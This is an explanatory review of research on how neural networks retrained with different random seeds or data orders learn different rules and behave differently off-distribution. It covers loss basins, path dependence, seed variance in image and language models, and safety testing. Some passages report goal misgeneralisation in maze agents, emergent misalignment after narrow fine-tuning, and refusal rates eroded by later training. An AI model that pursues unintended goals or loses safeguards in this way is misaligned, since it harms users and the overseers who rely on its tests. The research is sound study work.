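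One task was to judge whether one sentence implies another. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A network that only checks whether the sentences share their words will label both as implied. Juneja and colleagues found two groups of networks, with low barriers within each group and high barriers between them. Networks in the smaller group treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger group used its structure, though often through another shortcut, such as treating any clause in a sentence as implied by it. Networks fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases also fell into groups that differed in how well they handled rearranged words.

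The barriers were measured on ordinary test sentences, but they predicted how a network would treat sentences on which the strategies disagree. For these networks, the geometry of the loss therefore carried information about out-of-distribution behaviour that is largely absent from an ordinary accuracy score. The score would still carry some of this information, because the groups also differed somewhat in their ordinary test performance.

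More training didn't bring the groups together. In the paraphrase task, some networks near the edge of the weaker group moved towards the better one, but those near the weaker group's centre became more firmly settled there. Juneja and colleagues contrast this with image classifiers, where copies of one pre-trained network had generally ended in a single basin. They suggest that image networks may rely more on local textures and curves, whereas understanding a sentence requires a structure that covers all of it. Kwok and colleagues later found that longer pre-training usually made image networks more stable in fine-tuning, but that the BERT version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers on two language tasks.

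### Path dependence

If early events can commit a network to one strategy, the rule it learns depends on the history of training as well as on the data and objective. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) calls this path dependence and defines it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. The paper describes two extremes of path dependence in terms of circuits, which are parts of a network that each carry out a particular computation.

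| | Maximum path dependence | Minimum path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Different runs | Early circuits vary between runs and strongly affect the result | Results are highly consistent, and the order of learning doesn't matter |
| Late training | General properties stay roughly constant, so a check halfway through predicts the final model | General properties often change drastically |
| Early circuits | They are still in use at the end | New circuits often replace them completely |
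| Predicting the result | Requires following the order of learning step by step | A fixed preference, such as one for small circuits, might be almost enough |

Hebbar and Hubinger do not say which extreme is closer to the truth. They suspect, without offering proof, that the claims in each column go together, but note that consistency between runs and consistency over time could vary separately.

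Readers of the post cited two kinds of evidence for high path dependence. In reinforcement learning, different seeds often give quite different results, and a study of "ossification" found that earlier training can make a network less able to adapt to new data. As evidence against high path dependence, one reader cited induction heads, circuits that continue a repeated passage by finding what followed the same word earlier. They appear suddenly and at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes. Another reader doubted that there is one answer for all training procedures, and added that low path dependence is hard to establish because it would require showing that two networks are equivalent on practically all inputs.

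One reader was willing to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures because training results are so repeatable. Another person objected that repeatability across seeds isn't enough to rule out path dependence. If all but one in $10^{15}$ random starting points led to the same result, nobody would find the exception by trying seeds, but a simple intervention might still produce it. The objector's example was a small network with 500 hidden units. Training it for about 100 steps with a penalty on large weights, and then without the penalty, gave a different dividing line between the two classes than training without the penalty throughout. The difference lasted for at least 5,000 further steps.

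The first reader accepted that such interventions probably work but declined to call this path dependence, because the path makes almost no difference among the runs that the procedure normally produces. The disagreement is partly about a word, but the distinction also matters in practice. Engineers need to know how much results vary between seeds if they want to predict whether a second run will give the same rule, and how results respond to interventions if they want to change the rule.

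### Matched models that later diverge

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) tested an intervention of this kind on language models, which developers usually train in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of instructions paired with good responses. A further update might train it to favour answers that people or other models have preferred.

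Lu and colleagues took a partly pre-trained model with about a billion weights and continued its pre-training separately on six kinds of text, each time for only about 1 per cent as long as the training before it. One branch was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on safety text, which included harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers. All the branches then went through the same fine-tuning. Afterwards, the web and safety branches scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability.

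The next update was also the same for every branch and had nothing to do with safety, but it lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web branch and by 24.0 in the safety branch. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues instead rewarded the models for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches learned this equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and by 6.1 in the safety branch.

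The order of the texts mattered too. Two further branches were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, the branch trained on the safety text last lost 2.6 points, and the branch trained on it first lost 12.7.

The fine-tuned models had therefore matched on every measured score but differed in how they would respond to more training. However, the safety branch's advantage fell from about 9 points to about half a point when the final text made up only 0.01 per cent of the earlier training. That branch also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to identify harmful requests. Because the branches were trained on different texts, the study measures the effect of an intervention, not how much results vary between seeds.

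### When a model produces its own training data

In supervised training, the engineer fixes the examples in advance, and the network's answers don't affect which ones it trains on. In reinforcement learning, the network produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The next round uses answers from the changed network, so earlier answers affect later training.

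A simplified model of what can follow is an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball, which stand for two equally successful ways of solving a problem. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The proportion of red balls eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1. The first draw changes the proportion from a half to a third or two thirds, whereas the thousandth hardly changes it. Likewise, a model that happens to succeed early with one method will use it more often and so get more practice at it. The scores do not correct this imbalance if both methods succeed equally often.

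Rounding can be enough to make training runs diverge. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs with the same objective and, in exact arithmetic, the same gradient. The runs differed only in how the computer grouped and ordered its additions, but they produced models that reported their own failures differently. Such differences could also arise later in training, so an engineer can't assume that the first steps alone determine the final rule.

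### Repeating a run and explaining it

An engineer can still reproduce a network exactly by fixing every seed, the software, the hardware and the order of additions. In a control for the rounding experiment, the researchers ran the same configuration five times, and the results were identical to the last bit.

We can repeat a result without knowing why it occurred. Suppose a network trained with seed 17 learns the linear rule and one trained with seed 18 learns the hierarchical rule. It is true that the first network learned the linear rule because its seed was 17, but this doesn't help predict what seed 19 will do, since neighbouring seeds produce unrelated starting weights. An explanation would identify a property of the starting weights or the early training steps that leads to the linear rule whichever seed produces it. For the two-weight network, that property is the difference between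 the starting weights. Nobody has a comparable formula for a large network, although Juneja and colleagues suggest that a network's basin early in fine-tuning could predict its final strategy.

Researchers can sometimes explain how often a result occurs but not why it occurred in a particular run. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) describes four training runs on deliberately corrupted text that differed only in their seeds. In two runs the loss rose and stayed high, while the other two remained stable. With clean text, none of 20 seeds failed this way. The corruption explains why failures became more common, but not why those two seeds failed.

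Researchers can look for such explanations by repeating a run with only one weight, one batch or one rounding step changed. An unchanged rerun gives an identical network, so they can attribute any difference in the result to that change. It may still be hard to explain how the change caused the difference, because thousands of training steps follow it.

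## How differently do retrained networks behave?

Retrained networks usually score almost the same on new examples from the same source as the training data, even though they make different mistakes. Their scores can differ widely on other inputs, and in some experiments the networks follow opposite rules. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who trained the same network dozens or thousands of times with different seeds and compared the results.

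### Lucky seeds

*Calibrated Chaos* (Jordan, 2023) cites earlier work reporting that two random seeds can produce CIFAR-10 classifiers whose test scores differ by 1.3 percentage points. For most of the benchmark's history, the two best published methods were less than one point apart. Jordan nevertheless argues that it is useless to train many times and keep the network with the best score, and in his subtitle he calls the variation between runs "harmless and inevitable".

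Jordan trained a 9-layer network 60,000 times for each of several training lengths, changing only the random seed. After 64 passes through the data, the networks labelled 94.42 per cent of the test photographs correctly on average, and the best labelled more than 95 per cent correctly. Jordan then split the 10,000 test photographs into two halves. If the high scorers were better networks, those that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. This was true after four passes, but the correlation had almost disappeared after 64. By then, the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter beat the average by only 0.02 percentage points.

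The final version of the paper, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, explains this by treating each photograph as a biased coin that every training run tosses afresh. For example, 36.2 per cent of the networks got one particular photograph right, and 60.7 per cent got another right. If these successes are independent, 21.97 per cent of the networks should get both right, and 21.83 per cent did. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get photograph $i$ wrong, and $n$ the number of photographs. Independent errors would then give test scores a standard deviation of

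$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)}.$$

This comes to 0.145 percentage points, and the actual figure was 0.149. Real differences in quality would make the spread larger than the formula predicts, so we can estimate them from the small excess. Subtracting the variances gives $\sqrt{0.149^2-0.145^2}$, or about 0.03 points. Jordan's own estimate of how much the networks' accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar photographs is 0.033 points. He found almost the same figure, 0.034, for networks trained on ImageNet.

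The variation is "inevitable" because the networks are calibrated, which means that among the photographs that 30 to 40 per cent of them label "cat", about 30 to 40 per cent are cats. Calibrated networks must disagree about ambiguous photographs, which makes their scores vary on any finite test set. Jordan proved that for calibrated networks on a task with two classes, the variance of the score is roughly the error rate divided by $2n$, where $n$ is the number of test examples. With an error rate of 5 per cent and 10,000 test examples, the standard deviation is 0.16 points, even if all the networks are equally good.

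The variation between retrained networks is "harmless" to overall accuracy, but the networks still give different answers on some inputs. In the first version of Jordan's paper, two fully trained networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19 per cent of the test photographs. Calibrated networks disagree, on average, exactly as often as each is wrong. Summers and Dinneen's networks fit this pattern, since they were less accurate and disagreed about twice as often as Jordan's. An engineer who cares only about overall accuracy can ignore such disagreements, but they could matter a good deal to a person whose case is one of them.

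Scores other than accuracy may behave differently. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) applies the two-test-set comparison to certified robustness, roughly the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no sufficiently small change would alter the network's answer. For handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with a correlation of at least 96.6 per cent, but for a dataset called Mars Frost the correlation was weak. A seed's high score can therefore reflect a lasting property of the network in one task and mostly noise in another.

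Jordan reported two exceptions to his result. The first is unstable fine-tuning. When he fine-tuned the large version of BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, accuracy could vary by more than 15 points, and most of the variation was real. The second, which he found more interesting, is a test set that differs from the training data. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and tested them on sketches of the same kinds of object. The estimated real spread was 0.257 points, compared with 0.034 on ordinary photographs. With a spread of 0.257 points, a typical batch of 50 runs would contain two networks whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. Jordan left the cause open.

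### Corrupted photographs and unfamiliar cameras

D'Amour and colleagues had already found larger effects of this kind in 2020. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on ImageNet with different seeds. They then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to probe a particular aspect of a network's behaviour. One test used ImageNet photographs that a program had corrupted as heavily as the benchmark allows, and another used ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

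| Test photographs | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |

The spread in scores on pixelated photographs is 24 times the spread on the ordinary test. If the scores follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen networks will typically differ by nearly three points on pixelated photographs and by about a tenth of a point on the ordinary test. Pixelation is the most extreme case in the table, and changes in brightness had little effect on the spread. A network's ordinary score barely predicted its score on corrupted photographs, though the ordinary scores were so close together that they could hardly have predicted much.

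The small spread on ObjectNet still seems to reflect real differences. D'Amour and colleagues calculated how much the scores would vary if errors fell at random among the networks. The ordinary ImageNet scores varied about that much, in line with Jordan's later result, but the ObjectNet scores varied much more. Pairs of networks also gave different answers for 51 per cent of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 25 per cent of the ordinary photographs of the same classes. Some of that increase is expected, because networks that are wrong three times out of four can often disagree by giving different wrong answers.

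D'Amour and colleagues ran similar tests on medical systems designed for real use. Ten networks that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina differed only in the seed for fine-tuning. Their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on those from the four familiar types. Two of the networks were almost equally well calibrated on the familiar types, but clearly differed in calibration on the new one. Ten networks that identify skin conditions also varied more in accuracy on some skin types than on the test set as a whole. Chance could easily account for the extra variation on one of these skin types, which had 437 images. It was a less likely explanation for another, which had 798 images, but the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

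### One hundred copies of BERT

An average over many photographs doesn't show which rule a network follows. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) used test sentences that show whether a network follows grammar or a shortcut. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. The training sentences came from a standard dataset that nobody had designed to be ambiguous between two rules.

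On the ordinary test, all 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. They also largely agreed on individual examples. Of 9,815 sentence pairs, all 100 networks got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy, Min and Linzen then used HANS, a test set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. It covers 30 types of pair. The shortcut of answering "implied" whenever the words overlap is right for half of these types and wrong for the other half. Almost all the networks did well on the first half. The table shows four types from the second.

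| First sentence | Second sentence (not implied) | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 4 | 1 |
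| The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 0 | 5 | 2 |

In the first type, the subject and object change places. One network got none of these pairs right, while another got two thirds right. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the mean of 19 per cent indicates that most of the networks relied heavily on word overlap. None handled these pairs reliably. The seed affected how strongly a network relied on the shortcut, but it didn't divide the networks into a group that had learned the correct grammar and a group that hadn't. The networks agreed closely on the passive sentences in the third row, and almost all of their answers were wrong.

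McCoy, Min and Linzen thought the networks' weak inductive biases probably caused this variation. They expected even more variation if researchers also repeated the pre-training, which all 100 networks shared. The following year, D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times for each task. The seeds used at both stages affected how much the networks relied on stereotypes, such as those about gender.

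These experiments don't show whether the starting weights or the order of the examples matters more. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compares the two by combining five sets of starting weights with three data orders. Neither affected ordinary accuracy, but both affected out-of-distribution accuracy to a similar degree. The effect was at least 10 per cent in a plurality of cases and more than 90 per cent in the most extreme case.

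### Fifty seeds and two grammar rules

It is hard to know what evidence a network has seen for each rule when it is trained on natural text. Qin and colleagues controlled the evidence by generating their own sentences for the question task from a 72-word vocabulary. They trained a small six-layer language model from scratch on each version of the data, using the same 50 seeds. Every network scored 100 per cent on the ordinary test, where the linear and hierarchical rules agree. On sentences where the rules disagree, the results depended on both the data and the seed.

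Centre embedding was the data feature that mattered most. A centre-embedded clause, such as "who doesn't sing" in the unicorn example, comes between the subject and its verb. The training questions left out sentences with such clauses because the two rules disagree on them. But the networks also learned a second task, copying statements unchanged, and these statements could include centre-embedded clauses because copying involves no choice of auxiliary.

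When Qin and colleagues left out the copying task, or had the networks copy only statements without centre embedding, none of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule. When every copied statement had a centre-embedded clause, most networks favoured the hierarchical rule, even though the questions were the same.

Their explanation is based on how a language model predicts the next word. In a statement like "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", each auxiliary closely follows the noun or pronoun it belongs with, so a network can make its predictions from short sequences of neighbouring words. A centre-embedded clause separates the subject from its auxiliary by a varying number of words and adds another subject and verb. Qin and colleagues argue that representing the sentence as a tree of clauses is then more efficient. A network that has learned to do this for copied statements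 could use the same representation to form questions. The copied statements make the hierarchical rule easier to learn but don't rule out the linear one.

A second task gave similar results. The networks had to put a sentence such as "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with the subject, *zebra*, and gives *smiles*, while the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, *peacocks*, and gives *smile*. When only 5 per cent of the training sentences had centre embedding, most networks did worse than chance on sentences like this one, where the two rules give different answers. As that share rose towards 50 per cent, most networks came to succeed.

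#### Runs that don't settle

Some networks never settled on either rule. Their training loss and ordinary accuracy stayed steady, but their accuracy on the separating sentences kept rising and falling. To measure this, Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and calculated the average change between successive tests:

$$TV=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left|\text{Acc}_t-\text{Acc}_{t-1}\right|.$$

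Here $\text{Acc}_t$ is the accuracy at test $t$ and $|T|$ is the number of tests. The average change is 0.67 points for a network that climbs once from 0 to 100 per cent over 150 tests, and 60 points for one that alternates between 20 and 80 per cent.

They then trained networks on five mixtures of copied statements with and without centre embedding. In every mixture, the stable networks ended at either 100 or 0 per cent, meaning they always applied the same one of the two rules. When one kind of statement dominated, most runs settled on the corresponding rule. More runs were unstable when the mixture was more even. When 10 per cent of the statements lacked centre embedding, some seeds led to the hierarchical rule, others to the linear rule, and others to neither.

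An average over seeds can be misleading. If half the networks score 100 per cent and half score 0, the average is 50, but no network scores 50. An unstable network's final score also depends partly on when the engineer stops training. Qin and colleagues found two clear groups of scores only after excluding the unstable runs, so a researcher who looked only at final scores could mistake two distinct rules for a continuous range of ability.

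#### Varied sentence structures

The odds also depended on how many different sentence structures the copied statements contained. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have different words but the same structure. Qin and colleagues kept the number of statements fixed, gave all of them centre-embedded clauses, and varied the number of structures.

With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the networks learned neither rule in a general form. They applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen and failed on others. With between five and 20 structures, many runs oscillated. With 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

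Qin and colleagues also ran experiments in which 99 per cent of the copied statements had no centre embedding, and varied how many different structures appeared in the remaining 1 per cent. Few structures again led to memorisation and an intermediate number to instability, while many led to the linear rule. Data can therefore lead retrained networks to learn the same rule, but that rule may be the wrong one for English. The vocabulary, grammar and networks were small, and Qin and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to larger models or to models that learn many tasks at once.

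### Agents that pursue different objects

In reinforcement learning, agents that learn different rules can pursue different goals. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) studied a simulated agent rewarded for reaching a yellow line in a maze. A test maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent could go towards the right shape or the right colour. In an earlier study of this task, several agents trained with different seeds reliably went to the yellow gem. If the designer wanted the agent to find lines, this is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues something other than the goal its designer intended.

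Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the maze so that a training run took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes, and tested each in the same 1,000 new mazes. They recorded which object an agent reached first and how long it took. A competent agent needed about four steps, and one moving at random needed about 96. A competent agent would step on an object it couldn't see about 20 per cent of the time on its way to the line, so they counted reaching an object first in 80 per cent of the mazes as a full preference.

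Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents went for the gem, and a few had no clear preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same 100 agents went for the line and others for the gem. Most agents in both groups still moved through the maze efficiently.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the agents differed in which colour channel they relied on, although some had appeared to learn shape and others colour. The agents received each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and the green channel, so either is enough to find a yellow line. An agent that relied on the green channel would respond to a green line much as it had to the yellow one, while an agent that relied on the red channel could hardly detect the green line, so it went to the gem. The reward did not favour either channel.

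To test this, they trained 100 new agents in mazes with black backgrounds and made them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the lines accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the red line and the yellow gem, so the explanation is incomplete. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape after all.

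Some results were very rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. The researchers had searched the data in many ways for unusual agents, so such a case is less surprising than it would be in a single planned test. It still shows that a few trial runs can miss a result that the same procedure sometimes produces.

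### What a safety test can establish

A larger test set from the same source as the training data can't distinguish between rules that agree on inputs from that source, and neither can more training data of the same kind. The larger test set would even make Jordan's networks look more alike, although they differ on sketches. A developer who wants to know how a network will treat an unfamiliar kind of input has to test it on that kind.

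Choosing those inputs requires some idea of which rules the network might have learned. Judged only by the test with the red line and the yellow gem, the 100 maze agents would have seemed nearly all the same. Their differences showed only in the test with the green line. A single overall score can also hide such differences. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) makes this point about language models that behave badly in many situations after fine-tuning on a narrow task, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Two models can have the same rate of bad behaviour but behave badly in entirely different ways, so the paper's new benchmark measures eight kinds of behaviour separately. However, it compares different fine-tuning conditions rather than different seeds.

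A safety test provides direct evidence only about the network tested. If the developer retrains the network with a new seed, the new network needs its own test, even if the data and the ordinary score are the same. A developer who wants to make a claim about the whole training procedure has to test several runs, and rare behaviours can take many runs to find. If one run in 512 produces an unwanted behaviour, ten runs have about a 2 per cent chance of including an example, and the developer would need more than 1,500 runs for a 95 per cent chance. A developer who plans to release only one network can test that network thoroughly instead of testing many runs.

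These experiments don't show how often deployed models differ in ways that matter for safety. Qin and colleagues chose training data that fit more than one rule, whereas a commercial model's data may include many examples that settle which rule applies. The BERT and ImageNet experiments show that the effect also occurs outside artificial tasks, but those models date from 2020 or earlier and varied mostly in accuracy rather than dangerous behaviour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expect similar differences in larger models but point out that repeating their experiment on the most advanced ones would be infeasible.

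Some evidence from language models suggests that retrained networks can behave similarly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested whether changing the learning schedule could produce different solutions to one narrow fine-tuning task. It found no strong runs that fitted the training data at least as well and behaved better in general. The data and the pre-trained model may therefore have largely determined the result in this case. But the study changed the schedule rather than surveying many seeds, so it can't rule out rare exceptions.

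## Do larger models learn the same rules in every run?

Larger language models' next-word predictions on ordinary text vary less from run to run. But larger models don't always learn the same rule in every run. In one experiment, some of the larger networks learned one rule and others learned another, while the smaller networks mostly followed neither consistently.

The training objective is one reason to expect larger models to agree across runs. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss is lowest when these probabilities match how often each token comes next. Two models that matched perfectly would make identical predictions on text like their training data. Larger models come closer to a perfect match, so their predictions should differ less.

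### Four phases of agreement

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested this expectation. Let $p$ and $q$ be the next-token probabilities that two models give after the same stretch of text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{s}p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $s$. It is zero if the models agree exactly. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 while the other gives 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.51, or 0.37 if we swap the models. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of models and many stretches of text, so a low average means that the seed makes little difference to the predictions.

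Researchers studied Pythia, a family of openly released language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. They used five seeds for each size and 4,662 tokens of held-back text. Agreement between seeds rose and fell in four phases.

| Training steps (approximate) | Agreement between seeds | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Nearly the same probability for every token |
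| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Each token's overall frequency, almost regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | The models begin to use context |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models, mostly levels off in the smallest | The models use context more, including earlier passages |

The loss fell throughout, even while the models' predictions were moving apart. This is possible because predictions can get closer to the true probability while getting further from each other. Suppose the true probability of a word is 0.5 and two models both start at 0.1. If one moves to 0.3 and the other to 0.7, both are closer to 0.5, but they now differ by 0.4.

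In the last phase, runs of larger models converged again faster. Runs of the smallest models ended with about as much divergence between them as before training, when each model gave every token nearly the same probability. The renewed convergence began at about the time that induction heads formed, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these circuits may stabilise training, though the only evidence is that the two events coincide. They also warn that the small steps engineers use at the start of training may have affected the early phases.

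Convergence varied widely between types of word. Predictions from different seeds converged well for frequent tokens and for function words, such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions. They varied much more for rare tokens and content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives), and for rare tokens they differed more at the end of training than at the start. Because function words make up much of ordinary text, two models can be similar on average but differ on the words that carry most of a sentence's content. However, a high divergence doesn't necessarily mean that two models learned different rules, since they may rank the same word first but assign it different probabilities.

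### Fifty pre-training runs

For the repeated runs in *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new models at each of the five sizes, for a total of 50 runs including the five originals. The seed determined the starting weights and the contents of the training batches.

Van der Wal and colleagues concluded that pre-training is largely stable. Models of the same size usually reached similar scores, and their activations came to contain grammatical information at about the same time. But the models often gave different answers to individual multiple-choice questions. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa,

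$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the proportion of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5 around step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. If the models use each of four options equally often, chance agreement is 25 per cent, and a kappa of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of the questions. They would then disagree on more than a third of the questions, even with the same overall score.

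Agreement had been higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models had barely begun to answer better than chance. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that they were all giving the same wrong default answer. Kappa did not later recover the way the larger models' predictions did in Fehlauer and colleagues' study. The two results are compatible because the models' probabilities can move closer together while their top answers still differ, especially when two options are almost equally likely.

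Two of the ten models with 410 million weights had sudden rises in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy, and no smaller model stood out in this way. Ten runs per size are too few to show that size caused the failures. Fehlauer and colleagues included one of the two failed runs among the five they used, which probably made models of this size look less alike than they would have if all five runs had been stable.

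Some behaviour recurred in every run. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested Pythia models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, the models give "John" the higher probability. In nine further runs with 160 million weights, accuracy always fell below 50 per cent at some point, and the lowest scores averaged 27.7 per cent. In the original model of that size, the low point came at step 2,000, just after the phase in which overall agreement between seeds fell sharply. So models can share a particular mistake even when their predictions differ a good deal overall.

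All of these models are small. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of larger ones, ten copies of Llama-2-7B (seven billion weights) that other researchers trained from different seeds. None of the studies described here compares several full runs of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Such runs cost so much that researchers who want many seeds usually work with small models or repeat only part of the training.

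### When one run succeeds and another fails

Average performance on ordinary text can also hide a skill that one run learns and another doesn't. Language models sometimes seem to gain an ability suddenly as they get larger. Some researchers think the ability becomes available at a particular size. Others think the jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) propose that each run either learns the ability or doesn't, and that the probability of learning it changes gradually as models get larger.

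A made-up example shows how this could look like a jump. Suppose a successful run scores 90 per cent and a failed one scores 0, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. An engineer who trains one network at each size might get scores of 0, 0, 90, 90 and 90, and conclude that networks gain the skill at the third size. With different seeds, the scores could be 0, 90, 0, 90 and 90. The average score over many runs would rise steadily, from 9 to 27, 45, 63 and 81.

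To look for this pattern, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks of each size, with different seeds, to add long numbers. They trained the networks on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40 digits. A network can handle every length in its training data without having a procedure that works for longer numbers. The networks wrote each answer backwards and received hints about digit positions, which makes longer sums easier to learn. At many sizes, the scores on 40-digit sums fell into a high cluster and a low one.

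The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the proportion of runs that scored above 20 per cent mostly rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where high scores suddenly appeared. Zhao and colleagues take three layers to be the minimum depth the skill requires. Three-layer networks could still fail, however, and most runs succeeded only at larger sizes.

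The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. Exact-match scoring therefore doesn't explain the clusters.

#### Eighty versions of a pre-trained model

Zhao and colleagues then studied two pre-trained Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. They gave new random weights to the last attention layer (attention layers combine information from different positions in the text) and to the part that produces the output. They then continued training the whole model on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, repeating this procedure 80 times for each mixture.

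When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-weight models split into two groups, one scoring close to 0 and the other scoring 25 per cent or more. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so a score near 0 means a model didn't answer in the required format. The groups therefore differed mainly in whether they had learned the format, although some models in the higher-scoring group had also recovered some exam knowledge. All 80 of the 1.5-billion-weight models scored around 25 per cent or higher.

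The proportion of exam questions had a similar effect. At 5 per cent, most of the smaller models scored close to 0, and above 20 per cent, all of them scored at about the guessing level or better. The larger models also split, but at lower proportions. The larger models made five passes through their training data, compared with two for the smaller models, so size wasn't the only difference.

The researchers randomised only the upper part of each of these 80 versions, and the lower layers began with weights from a single pre-training run. The experiment shows that a larger model can relearn a skill more reliably from this shared start, but not that models from 80 full pre-training runs would learn the same rules.

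#### More consistent networks, different rules

The question task gave a different result. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks at each depth on data in which 90 per cent of the additional sentences favoured the hierarchical rule. The questions themselves fit both rules, as in the earlier work by Qin and colleagues. On sentences where the rules disagree, most three-layer networks scored around 70 per cent, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0 per cent.

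Additional capacity let the larger networks apply a rule without exceptions, but the seed still affected which rule they applied. Two larger networks could therefore differ more from each other than two smaller ones. Two three-layer networks that both score 70 per cent agree on at least 40 per cent of the sentences, since each is wrong on only 30 per cent. A six-layer network that follows the hierarchical rule and one that follows the linear rule agree on none.

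### Cases with less variation

Seeds matter less when the required grammar is clear from the training data. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) created 96 artificial languages by rewriting the same English material with different word orders and endings. They trained three copies of GPT-2-small (about 124 million weights) on each language. The three copies differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data.

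They tested 34 points of grammar, many of them about phrases that turn an event into a noun, such as "John's destruction of the city". Each test had 100 pairs of sentences, and each pair had one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical one. In one language, for example, "He likes readingca bookob" is correct and "He likes readsca bookob" is wrong. A model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length.

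For each of the 3,264 combinations of language and grammar point, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld calculated the gap between the best and worst seed on a scale from 0 to 1. The median gap was 0.020, the mean was 0.061, and 90% of the gaps were at most 0.160. For models that do well above chance, these figures correspond to about 1, 3 and 8 percentage points of accuracy. The largest gaps tended to be on grammar points that were hard for the models.

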